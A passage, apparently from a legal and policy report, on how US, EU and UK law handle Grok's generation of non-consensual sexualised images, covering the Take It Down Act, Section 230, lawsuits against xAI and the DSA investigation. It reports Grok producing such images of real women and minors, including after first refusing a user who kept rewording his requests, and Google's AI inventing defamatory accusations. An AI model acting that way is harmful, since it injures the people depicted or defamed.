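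The next day the FTC sent letters warning 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law, because victims had no way to request removal. In the letters, the FTC did not object to the tools making the pictures, which the removal section of the Act does not forbid. A nudification website could in principle satisfy the Act by adding a removal form and responding to requests on time.

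Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. All but Apple had some way to report a fake nude by the deadline, and X's app had an option that mentioned the Act by name. But X also had a form in 2024, and the Michigan researchers got no answer when they used it. No comparable test of X appears to have come out since May. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, so outsiders can't easily check whether X now answers requests.

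In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a reminder about using the complaint site. By early December, no FTC action against X or xAI under the Act had become public. The government lawsuits over Grok's pictures have come from the states, most recently from two Democratic attorneys general, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

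Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had told Indicator that platforms close to the Trump administration, and X in particular, might face few consequences whether or not they complied. The lack of public action is consistent with her prediction but doesn't confirm it, because X may be removing pictures on time, or the FTC may be investigating in private.

In a separate matter, X asked the FTC on 15 May, four days before the removal duty began, to cancel or change a 2022 order that requires the company to report regularly on its handling of user data. *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected* (Budington, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies urged the FTC to refuse.

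### Removing too much

The Act also gives platforms a reason to delete lawful pictures. A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 if it wrongly keeps a picture, but it is immune from any claim over a picture it wrongly removes in good faith. Pfefferkorn described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never". She was especially worried about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", because he felt nobody was treated worse online.

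The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative shares some of these concerns, even though it campaigns for victims. It called the removal process "highly susceptible to abuse" because the Act contains no safeguards against false complaints. It also pointed out that people may have no recourse if a platform removes their lawful pictures.

The Act's text largely supports them. A request has to include a statement of good faith, but the removal section has no penalty for lying in it, and the Act does not require the platform to let the person who posted the picture respond. The platform does have immunity only if it acts on "facts or circumstances" from which the unlawful publication is apparent. But few platforms are likely to examine those facts for long, because they have 48 hours to decide and nothing to gain from keeping the picture up.

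For pictures Grok makes, however, the dilemma is much smaller. xAI has the original photograph and the user's request, so if the woman in the picture writes that she never agreed, there is little left to investigate. Satire and pictures people requested of themselves are harder cases.

### Did the Act discourage people?

A law can also deter people from posting. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for this effect on three websites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. One was 4chan, a largely anonymous message board. The paper does not name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors.

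The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. About a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, closed down and blamed the loss of a service provider. The researchers treated the two events as a single shock. For each deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections of the same website into a weighted mix that had followed a similar trend before the shock. They used this mix to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the shock.

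Activity went up. Compared with the estimate, there were about 737 more posts a week in the deepfake section of the first unnamed website, 103 more in the AI section of the second, and 3,300 more on 4chan's board for adult requests. The second website's "fakes" and "celebrities" sections showed no clear change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% were requests for AI-made or otherwise faked sexual images, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

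To see whether chance could explain these results, the researchers repeated the calculation for the ordinary sections, as if the shock had targeted them. The first website's deepfake section departed further from its estimate than any of the 26 others. 4chan's board also ranked first, but among only ten, so that result is weaker.

The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these websites did not collapse. It is weaker evidence that the Act increased that activity, although the researchers refer to posts that the Act "caused". Users displaced from MrDeepfakes may have moved to these websites, and AI tools were improving throughout the period, which would increase activity in deepfake sections more than in ordinary pornography. On the first website, the rise began in March, before the House voted.

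The data also end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so the study can't show whether the removal duty works. It does suggest that the threat of prosecution alone did not deter these people, and the researchers saw no sign that the websites were taking pictures down. The study also doesn't cover X, which can suspend the accounts its users post under and, as a large company, has more to lose from a fine.

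### Why removal comes too late

The 48 hours begin only when the platform receives a valid request, so the victim must first discover the picture, find the form and fill it in. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* cites research showing that attention to online posts peaks within about 30 hours, so a platform can meet the deadline after most viewers have already seen the picture. Removal still helps because it stops later viewers from finding the picture, but a classmate or an employer may already have seen it.

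Lawmakers have long relied on notice and takedown for copyright, where someone has to obtain a film and upload it before anyone can complain. A Grok user can make and publish a picture with one sentence, but the victim has to submit a signed request for each new one. X now has 48 hours to remove an image. At the average rate in the New York Times' count from early January, Grok would post about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in that time. Many of those would not meet the Act's definition, but even if only a small fraction did, victims would have to submit a large number of requests.

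Removing a picture also leaves the original photograph on X, because there is nothing wrong with the original, and the user can ask Grok to alter it again. Li told Hindi that the law "still leaves survivors doing the work", from searching for the pictures to reporting them again when they reappear on another website.

xAI could make one report count for more. It could block further edits of the photograph that a victim has complained about, or check whether the same user has asked for similar pictures of her. The Act does not require either. X could remove every reported picture within 48 hours while Grok went on making new ones of the same woman, and X would be meeting its removal duty the whole time.

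## Who is legally responsible for what the model makes?

The duty to remove a picture does not include compensating the person in it or stopping Grok from making another one. She has to go to court for either of those. She can sue the user who asked for the picture, the developer whose model made it, or the platform that published it. xAI is the developer and also owns the platform, so in practice she can sue the user, who is a stranger, or xAI, a large company.

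The user is the easiest to blame because he asked for the picture. In January 2026, the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims recover $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly make or share such pictures (Baldocchi, *Defective by Design?*, 2026). But a victim has to find the user first, and more than half of victims do not know who made the pictures, according to testimony in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The user may also have no money, and winning against him does not stop other people from sending Grok the same request.

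To sue the company, she needs to show that the company itself did something wrong. She could argue that X published the picture, or that xAI made it or sold an unsafe product. In the United States, the obvious defence to most of these claims is Section 230.

### What Section 230 covers

Under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If a man makes a fake nude of a woman with ordinary photo-editing software and uploads it to X, she can sue him but generally not X, even if X was slow to remove it.

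The protection covers only information provided by "another information content provider". Congress defined an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so two parties can be responsible for the same picture. If xAI helped create the picture, it loses the protection even if the user helped too.

Courts read "in part" narrowly, because every website formats and arranges what its users post. They ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing website, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Those questions allegedly broke housing law, so the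 court held that the website had helped create the unlawful content and had no protection for it. The website kept its protection for what users wrote in a blank box, where they could write whatever they liked, even though some of it was discriminatory.

The court also gave the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. The writer supplied almost the whole message, but the editor's deletion made it defamatory.

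### Who provides a generated picture?

A typical Grok user supplies a few words and a lawful photograph of someone else. Grok adds the naked or nearly naked body that the woman in the photograph is suing over. That looks like a material contribution, and a much bigger one than deleting a word.

xAI's own instructions to Grok strengthen this argument. The lawyers in a Californian class action quote them in their complaint, Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026). By default, the instructions placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. A separate safety instruction covered CSAM but, according to the complaint, not fake pictures of adult women.

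xAI's best answer is that Grok is like the blank box. It does the same work for a user who wants to see himself on a beach as for one who undresses a colleague. The second picture is unlawful because it shows a real person who did not consent, and only the user chose her. Jess Miers, an internet lawyer, made a broader argument of this kind in Techdirt in 2023. She compared chatbots to search engines and autocomplete, which also respond to users with material that originally came from other people.

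Comparing Grok to the blank box has the same weakness as comparing it to a pen. Users of Roommates.com wrote every word in the box themselves, whereas Grok makes the picture. The definition includes anyone responsible "in part", so the user's guilt does not clear xAI. The company would have a better case if a user uploaded a picture that was already explicit and asked Grok to sharpen it.

X could also argue that xAI is the "other" provider, since the two are different companies on paper, and that X only hosted what xAI's model posted. This would leave xAI exposed to liability, and because both companies have the same owner, it might not save that owner much money. The class action names only xAI as a defendant.

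Some claims fall outside Section 230. It does not block federal prosecutions, although courts have mostly refused to extend that exception to civil suits based on criminal laws. It also has an exception for intellectual property, but appeals courts disagree about whether this includes a person's right under state law to control the commercial use of her face. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal law, so the exception would not help the Californian plaintiffs, who rely on a state law.

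### Has a court decided?

No US court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for what its generative model produces. Baldocchi writes that platforms offering generative AI "receive protection" under it, but cites only the law itself and a news article. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same in 2023, in a passing comment that is not legally binding. At a hearing about YouTube's recommendations, he said that an AI that writes poetry is doing more than selecting other people's content.

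One of the closest precedents is the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's lawsuit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness. Forrest alleged that Meta's own software had helped put the advertisements together. In 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta had not shown at that stage that its tools were neutral. Pitts is also hearing the Californian class action against xAI.

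The text of the law favours the victims, at least when Grok has added the nudity. But courts have not yet had to decide the question, and they may read the law differently.

### Grok as a defective product

A plaintiff can try to avoid the question of who provided the content by suing over the product's design. Manufacturers are liable for badly designed products, whether or not they published anything. Ashley St. Clair used this theory when she sued xAI in January.

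In New York, where she sued, she would have to show that Grok's design was not reasonably safe and that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. A jury would weigh Grok's usefulness against the danger.

A plaintiff has a stronger case if they can point to a safer design the company could have used. The lawyers in the Californian case list several safeguards, including filters on requests, automatic checks of finished pictures and training data without sexual material. They allege that competitors use these safeguards and that xAI did not implement them properly.

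They also suggest that xAI could have prevented Grok from posting such pictures in public, and could have let it delete its own posts when the person shown complained. These two suggestions may be the most useful to the plaintiffs, because neither would have changed what Grok could draw, so xAI could hardly argue that they would have ruined the product. But these measures would not have helped someone whose abuser kept the pictures to himself.

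Courts have ruled differently on whether this gets around Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they blamed for a fatal car crash. Their claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. But in *Joan Doe v. Snap, Inc* (2025), a Delaware Superior Court judge dismissed a girl's claims against Snap, Verizon and Apple, including one for defective design. The judge found that another user had created the content "entirely", according to the passage that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, quotes in *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*.

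A plaintiff therefore can't avoid Section 230 just by calling something a design defect if the claim is really about another user's content. That reasoning is less of a threat to Grok's victims, because no user created Grok's pictures alone. But under it, a judge may still ask who made the picture, the question the product theory was supposed to avoid.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product", though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI so far as they concerned the design of its app. Product liability also developed mainly around physical injury and property damage, while the woman who began the Californian case describes distress, embarrassment and about five hours of unpaid time off work. Perhaps for this reason, her lawyers relied on several legal theories. The complaint contains eleven claims, including negligence, public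 nuisance and defamation, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

### Where the lawsuits stand

That woman, from South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. By her account, she reported the altered picture several times a day, and X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

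Three more people have since joined her as plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). An X user from Ohio found at least six altered pictures. A man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph of himself found two. The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. She is not alleged to use X, and the pictures were not on it, so her claim tests whether xAI is responsible just for making an image.

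So far, much of the dispute has been about where and when to hold the case. X's terms send disputes to northern Texas, and xAI wanted to move the case there and pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" on notices of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen. On 28 September the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July, the plaintiffs won the right to stay anonymous because their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

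St. Clair has done worse on the same issue. St. Clair, who is Jewish, sued in New York over pictures that included one of her in a bikini covered with swastikas. xAI almost immediately countersued her for not bringing the case in Texas, Fortune (2026) reported. A federal judge in New York then denied her an emergency order against the company, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026).

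xAI's side also had a remarkable argument about how she had accepted its terms. An employee of X's safety team stated that she had done so by asking Grok to remove the pictures, according to her lawyer's filing, which Ars Technica quotes. Her lawyer replied that she had had little choice, since Grok might have kept the pictures up or made more.

In April St. Clair asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's countersuit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*, 2026). In July the New York judge refused to delay transferring her own case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene, because she had not shown that the appeals court was likely to rule in her favor (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026).

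A victim's ability to sue near home may therefore depend on what she clicked when the platform showed her its terms. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about when updated terms bind existing users, and that the details of the screen matter a lot.

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California on 16 March under laws on CSAM and California's unfair competition law, according to Law360's *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026). They allege that Grok turned ordinary photographs of them into sexual images that spread online. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) described the case as a possible test of Section 230. Michigan Public (2026) reported that plaintiffs from Wyoming and Wisconsin joined the case in July, and that it is now also against Stability AI, another developer of image generators.

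Two families in Arkansas have also sued, alleging that someone used Grok to make CSAM of their daughters, who are under 15. In London, the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim over fake sexualised pictures of herself. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes her claim as a test of whether the developer is responsible for what its users make. The plaintiff in another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive pictures that Grok itself made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If she can prove this, xAI will find it harder to call Grok a neutral tool.

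SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. This suggests that the company takes the risk seriously, though it is not an admission.

### What Starbuck v. Google decided

On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation case against Google, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), though the case concerns text, not pictures. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued over 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the statements are all invented, and Google does not contend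 that any of them are true.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. Starbuck had described two people who asked him about such claims, and alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was relying on a chatbot he accused of making things up. The judge accepted the figure anyway, because at this stage a plaintiff in Delaware only has to allege something possible. Starbuck will need better evidence at trial, because a chatbot's claim about its own records is poor evidence.

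The parties treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he must also prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He sent Google's legal department two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements came after them. The judge found it possible that the letters reached the right people, who then did nothing.

If complaints can give a company the knowledge needed for liability, xAI's legal position gets worse with every report about Grok that it ignores. A private person, such as the woman from South Carolina, usually has to prove only that the company was careless.

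Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. OpenAI had shown that the one reader of ChatGPT's false statement had seen warnings about accuracy. Judge Adams treated that case as different because the Georgia judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while nobody in Delaware had yet established which warnings Google's users saw. Google may still win with this argument later.

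In its motion, Google did not invoke Section 230 and assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on either question. Google may have left Section 230 out for tactical reasons, but it would probably have been harder to use here than in a case about Grok's pictures, because a Grok user at least asks for the picture, while the invented accusations against Starbuck appear to have come only from Google's AI.

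Defamation is a worse fit for pictures in another respect. It requires a false statement of fact, and anyone who reads a request to undress a woman directly above Grok's reply knows the picture is fake. But the woman from South Carolina says her picture had no label, so people who saw a copy elsewhere could have thought it was real.

### xAI sues a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a user, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened several accounts under false identities and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The complaint opens with a January post in which Musk threatened users with consequences, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The man had not publicly responded when The Next Web reported the case.

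xAI says that Grok refused his requests and that he kept changing them. This makes him look more guilty, but it isn't a complete defence of Grok. On xAI's own account, the model eventually made the pictures for someone whose earlier requests it had just refused. The plaintiffs in California could use the same facts to argue that the safeguards were badly designed.

The company wants the court to bar him from Grok and award damages. It also relies on its indemnity clause, which requires users to cover its costs and losses from any claim "in any way related to" their use of the service. Techdirt found no sign that his victims had sued xAI, so he may not yet have any such losses to cover.

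Suppose one of them sues xAI and wins $1 million. xAI would have to pay her, and could then demand the $1 million and its lawyers' fees from him. The clause only determines whether he or xAI bears the cost. If he has only $20,000, xAI would still bear nearly all of it.

The clause does not affect the victim's claim. She never agreed to it, and two parties cannot sign away a third person's right to sue. She does not have to sue the user first or prove that he cannot pay. xAI also cannot use the clause to pass criminal liability on to the user.

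A victim who has used Grok herself is in a weaker position. If asking Grok to delete a picture counts as accepting xAI's terms, as xAI argued against St. Clair, then a victim who does so also accepts the indemnity clause. Read literally, the clause might require her to pay xAI's costs in a case about her own abuse. xAI does not appear to have asked for this, and a court would probably be reluctant to allow it.

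xAI may also struggle to enforce the clause against users. In August, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a privacy case, that neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen had given a user clear enough notice to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026). If there was no contract, there was no promise to indemnify anyone. Her decision does not bind the court in Texas, and a man who opened several accounts may have seen different screens.

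Texas law, if it applies, creates another problem because Texas courts generally enforce a promise to pay for another party's negligence only if the contract says so specifically and conspicuously. The clause that Techdirt quotes covers "any and all claims" but does not mention negligence by xAI, which is mostly what victims who sue xAI would allege.

The court may never answer these questions in this case. As one of Techdirt's readers pointed out, a defendant like this one might not defend himself, and xAI could then win by default. The company would have a judgment to cite against other users, although no one would have argued the other side.

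### Can the EU's hosting exemption cover Grok's own posts?

In the EU, the dispute is about similar wording in the Digital Services Act. Its hosting exemption covers only "information provided by a recipient of the service", usually a user, and lasts until the host knows of the illegal content. X can clearly rely on the exemption when a user uploads a fake nude made elsewhere. If Grok's account posts the picture, X has to argue that the user provided it.

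The Act's recitals make it difficult for a platform to claim the exemption for what its own model makes. Under recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. The EU's Court of Justice had already limited the protection to hosts with a neutral role. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it ruled that eBay could lose the protection by helping sellers improve the presentation of their offers or promote them. A platform whose own model generates a picture plays a much more active role than that.

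X could reply that the user provides both the photograph and the instruction, and that no employee sees the result before it appears. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the same court ruled that automatically indexing and recommending videos did not by itself give a host knowledge of illegal ones. That ruling helps X argue that automated processing alone doesn't give it knowledge of illegal images. It doesn't help X argue that the user provided the image, because YouTube's users had uploaded the videos themselves, while Grok generates the image.

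Most of the academic debate has been about chatbots in general. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued that such models are not hosts under the Digital Services Act, because users request the information rather than provide it. Beatriz Botero Arcila, in *Is it a Platform? Is it a Search Engine? It's ChatGPT!* (2023), was more open to treating them as intermediaries, since people use chatbots much as they use search engines. That comparison is most convincing when a chatbot summarises other people's web pages, and much less so when Grok makes a picture.

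In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI at the request of Campact, a German campaigning organisation. Grok had posted on its X account that Campact was funded with taxpayers' money, which Campact denied. The court reportedly held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it on Grok's account. On that reasoning, xAI could not treat the statement as a user's content.

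The reasoning would apply well to Grok's pictures, because the same account posted them. But courts grant such orders quickly and often without a full hearing, and this one required xAI to stop making a false claim, not to pay compensation. Other courts do not have to follow it. The reasoning also depends on the account being public, so it would not necessarily cover a picture in a private chat.

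A ruling from Munich may help clarify who is responsible for what a model produces in private chats. In November 2025, the regional court there held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple requests. The case was about copyright, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling. If other courts accept the reasoning, responsibility would depend partly on how much work the user had to do to get the output. AI Forensics' finding that Grok complied with plain requests would then count against xAI, while a user who had spent hours getting around Grok's safeguards would bear more of the responsibility.

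Without the hosting exemption, xAI could be liable for a bikini picture from the moment Grok posted it, even if nobody had reported it. The woman pictured would still have to show that it violated her rights under national law, such as the right to her own image.

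## What must a platform do under EU and UK law before it adds its own AI?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for risks in advance, and the UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule. By contrast, a woman can rely on her right to her own image only after somebody has made a picture of her. Neither act requires a company to get permission before it launches an AI feature. The company assesses the risk itself, and a regulator may later check whether it did so properly.

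### The yearly assessment

The strictest duties in the DSA apply to "very large" online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one, as are Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 34 requires such a platform to assess the systemic risks that come from its service "and its related systems", or from the way people use the service. The assessment has to cover:

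- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Only the first of these depends on the content being illegal. A bikini edit of a stranger may be lawful in some countries and not covered by the US Take It Down Act, but X would still have to consider it as a risk to women's dignity and well-being.

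The work follows a yearly cycle:

1. The platform judges how severe and how likely each harm is. It has to take into account its algorithms, its moderation, and its terms and conditions "and their enforcement".
2. Under Article 35, it takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It might change the design of a feature, for example, or test an algorithm.
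3. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks whether it has met its duties and gives an opinion. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't.
4. The platform publishes reports on the assessment, its measures and the audit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirms in its guidance that this is an annual duty.

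The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €180 million for a company with sales of €3 billion. X's maximum could be much higher because SpaceX's revenue might count too. The DSA measures the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU competition law often means a whole corporate group.

### Before a risky feature goes live

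In addition to the yearly report, Article 34 requires a platform to assess these risks before it launches any "functionalities" that will probably have a "critical impact" on them. The DSA does not define "critical", so the company is the first to judge whether a new feature qualifies.

Letting Grok edit strangers' photographs in public, as X did from the spring of 2025, almost certainly qualified. Nudification apps were already a known problem, so X could easily have foreseen what some users would ask for. An assessment at that point would have had to consider who was in the photographs, whether they could refuse, and how many people would see the result. X might then have let people edit only pictures from their own accounts, or shown them the result in private first, neither of which depends on a filter that recognises nudity.

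The wording may cover gradual change less well. In July 2025, Grok Imagine made the existing feature more dangerous by keeping faces more recognisable, but X could argue that a better model is not a new "functionality". The yearly assessment should still have covered the change, though possibly months after the launch.

### Does Article 14 make a platform treat its AI like its users?

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" when it applies and enforces its restrictions. This looks like the obvious remedy when a platform enforces rules against users that its own AI breaks. A company that suspends users for posting a kind of picture that its own chatbot posts freely is hardly being objective.

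But the paragraph covers only "the restrictions referred to in paragraph 1". Those are restrictions on the use of the service "in respect of information provided by the recipients of the service", meaning the people and companies that use it. On a literal reading, Article 14 requires X to be fair when it moderates what users post but does not apply to what X posts itself.

The DSA's definition of "content moderation" also covers only information that users ("recipients of the service") provide. Platforms must publish yearly figures on their content moderation, so X has to report how many of its users' posts it removed, but arguably not how many of Grok's. This may help explain why the public can see how many accounts X suspends but not how often Grok breaks the same rules.

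The limit makes sense because lawmakers were concerned with protecting users whose posts are removed for no good reason, and a chatbot doesn't need that protection. *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation*, by Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh, discusses platform terms mainly as a threat to users' freedom of expression.

Grok's pictures could still be brought under Article 14 in two ways. One is to accept X's claim that the user is responsible for the output. If the user "provided" the picture, X's restriction on it falls within paragraph 1, and X must enforce that restriction diligently. X needs the same claim to benefit from the hosting exemption, so it would be awkward for the company to rely on it when sued but deny it when a regulator asks about Article 14.

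The other way is to treat xAI as a recipient. The definition includes companies that use a service to make information accessible, and xAI is legally separate from the Irish company that runs X in Europe. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on X, so X might have to apply its rules to that account as it does to any other. This reading fits the definition fairly well, but a court could find it artificial because the two companies have the same owner and X promotes Grok as part of its service.

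No court appears to have decided between these readings. Even under the narrowest one, X has some duties, because a request to undress someone is itself information that a user provides. X would have to enforce its ban on such requests objectively and could not, for instance, enforce it less strictly against paying subscribers.

For the chatbot's own posts, Article 34 is a much firmer basis. The DSA defines illegal content as "any information" that breaks EU or national law, whoever provided it, and the platform has to assess how such content spreads through its service. It also has to consider how enforcing its terms affects the risks. If X enforces a rule against users and ignores it for Grok, the difference belongs in the assessment. But Article 34 doesn't oblige X to treat the two equally. If X reduced the harm in some other way, it could keep a double standard.

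### Three risk reports without Grok

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) summarises her forthcoming study of X's three yearly risk reports. She found that none of them mentions Grok or assesses it as a risk.

X's reports do acknowledge generative AI as a significant source of risk for illegal content, disinformation and fundamental rights, as AI Forensics noted. The measures they describe include labels for manipulated media and hash matching, which can't detect a picture that Grok has just made.

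The first report is a weak example because X had no Grok image feature to assess at the time. X's duties under the DSA began in August 2023, a year before Grok made any images on X. The 2025 report is much harder to excuse, because Grok had begun editing strangers' photographs in public that spring. X should also have completed a fourth assessment by now, since Meta, whose duties began at the same time, has done four. That assessment would be X's first since the scandal and would show whether the company still leaves Grok out.

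Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok to see whether the law could legitimately be read to allow the omission. She found that the company offers Grok in three variants and concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a "related system". In both cases X should have included it.

Her conclusion is convincing for the Grok account and for the chatbot inside X. X's help page calls Grok "an enhancement of X's functions", which is close to admitting that Grok is part of the service. Her conclusion is less certain for the standalone app and website. AI Forensics believes the DSA does not currently cover these, and warns that harmful features can stay available there while regulators concentrate on X.

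X could make a more ambitious argument from Article 2 of the DSA, which excludes services that are not intermediaries, even if people reach them through one. An intermediary carries or stores other people's information, and some scholars argue that a generative model does neither. If they are right, X could claim that Grok is a separate service that the DSA does not regulate, even though it is available on X.

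This argument might work for a conversation that nobody else sees, but it doesn't work well for public replies, because X has to assess what spreads through X, and Grok's pictures spread there. X also had to assess the "Edit Image" button, which sent its users to the standalone website, and any posting of the results back on X. The button was part of X's design and the posting was a use of X, so this holds whether or not the website itself is a "related system".

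A picture that someone makes in the standalone app and keeps is still not covered. The EU's AI Act fills some of this gap because it regulates developers. xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice under the Act, which commits it to identify risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. AI Forensics wants the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI kept this commitment. An EU ban on nudification tools also took effect in December 2026.

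Vergnolle also criticises how X dealt with child abuse. X's reports treat protecting minors mostly as checking users' ages. One report calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classifies its spread as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it. That rating might have been defensible for known images that users upload, but it could not have covered Grok, which X had not assessed.

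Her article overstates CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children by treating it as a minimum count of CSAM, but her criticism of the reports doesn't depend on this claim.

### The Commission's investigation of Grok

The Commission was asking X about Grok before the undressing scandal. IT-Online reported that on 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts of that July. On 8 January 2026 it extended an order for X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January.

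According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is investigating whether X diligently assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also investigating whether X carried out a special assessment before launching features with a critical impact, and sent the Commission the report. The Commission also widened its older investigation of X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see.

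The question about the special assessment should be the easier one to answer. If X never wrote one, the Commission only has to show that a feature such as public image editing was likely to have a critical impact. If X did, the Commission has to judge whether the assessment was good enough, which companies can dispute for years. The published yearly reports don't show whether X wrote one, since it could be a separate document that outsiders have not seen.

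Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission may impose measures during the investigation if X makes no significant changes, and that it could also accept commitments from X. X's changes in January may have made an emergency order harder to justify, because Grok was producing far fewer such pictures in public by the time the investigation began.

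By early December 2026 the Commission had published no preliminary findings on Grok, and on 3 December Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. In July the Commission approved X's action plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X probably submitted that plan because an earlier decision about transparency required it to propose corrections, so the approval shouldn't be mistaken for a settlement over Grok.

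### Is the Commission slow?

The Commission issues preliminary findings to tell a company what it thinks the company did wrong. The company can then inspect the file and reply before any final decision. In late 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings in two other cases about risk assessment.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, design and transparency | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
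| TikTok, recommendations | February 2024 | November 2026 | Almost 33 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 months |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Over 10 months so far |

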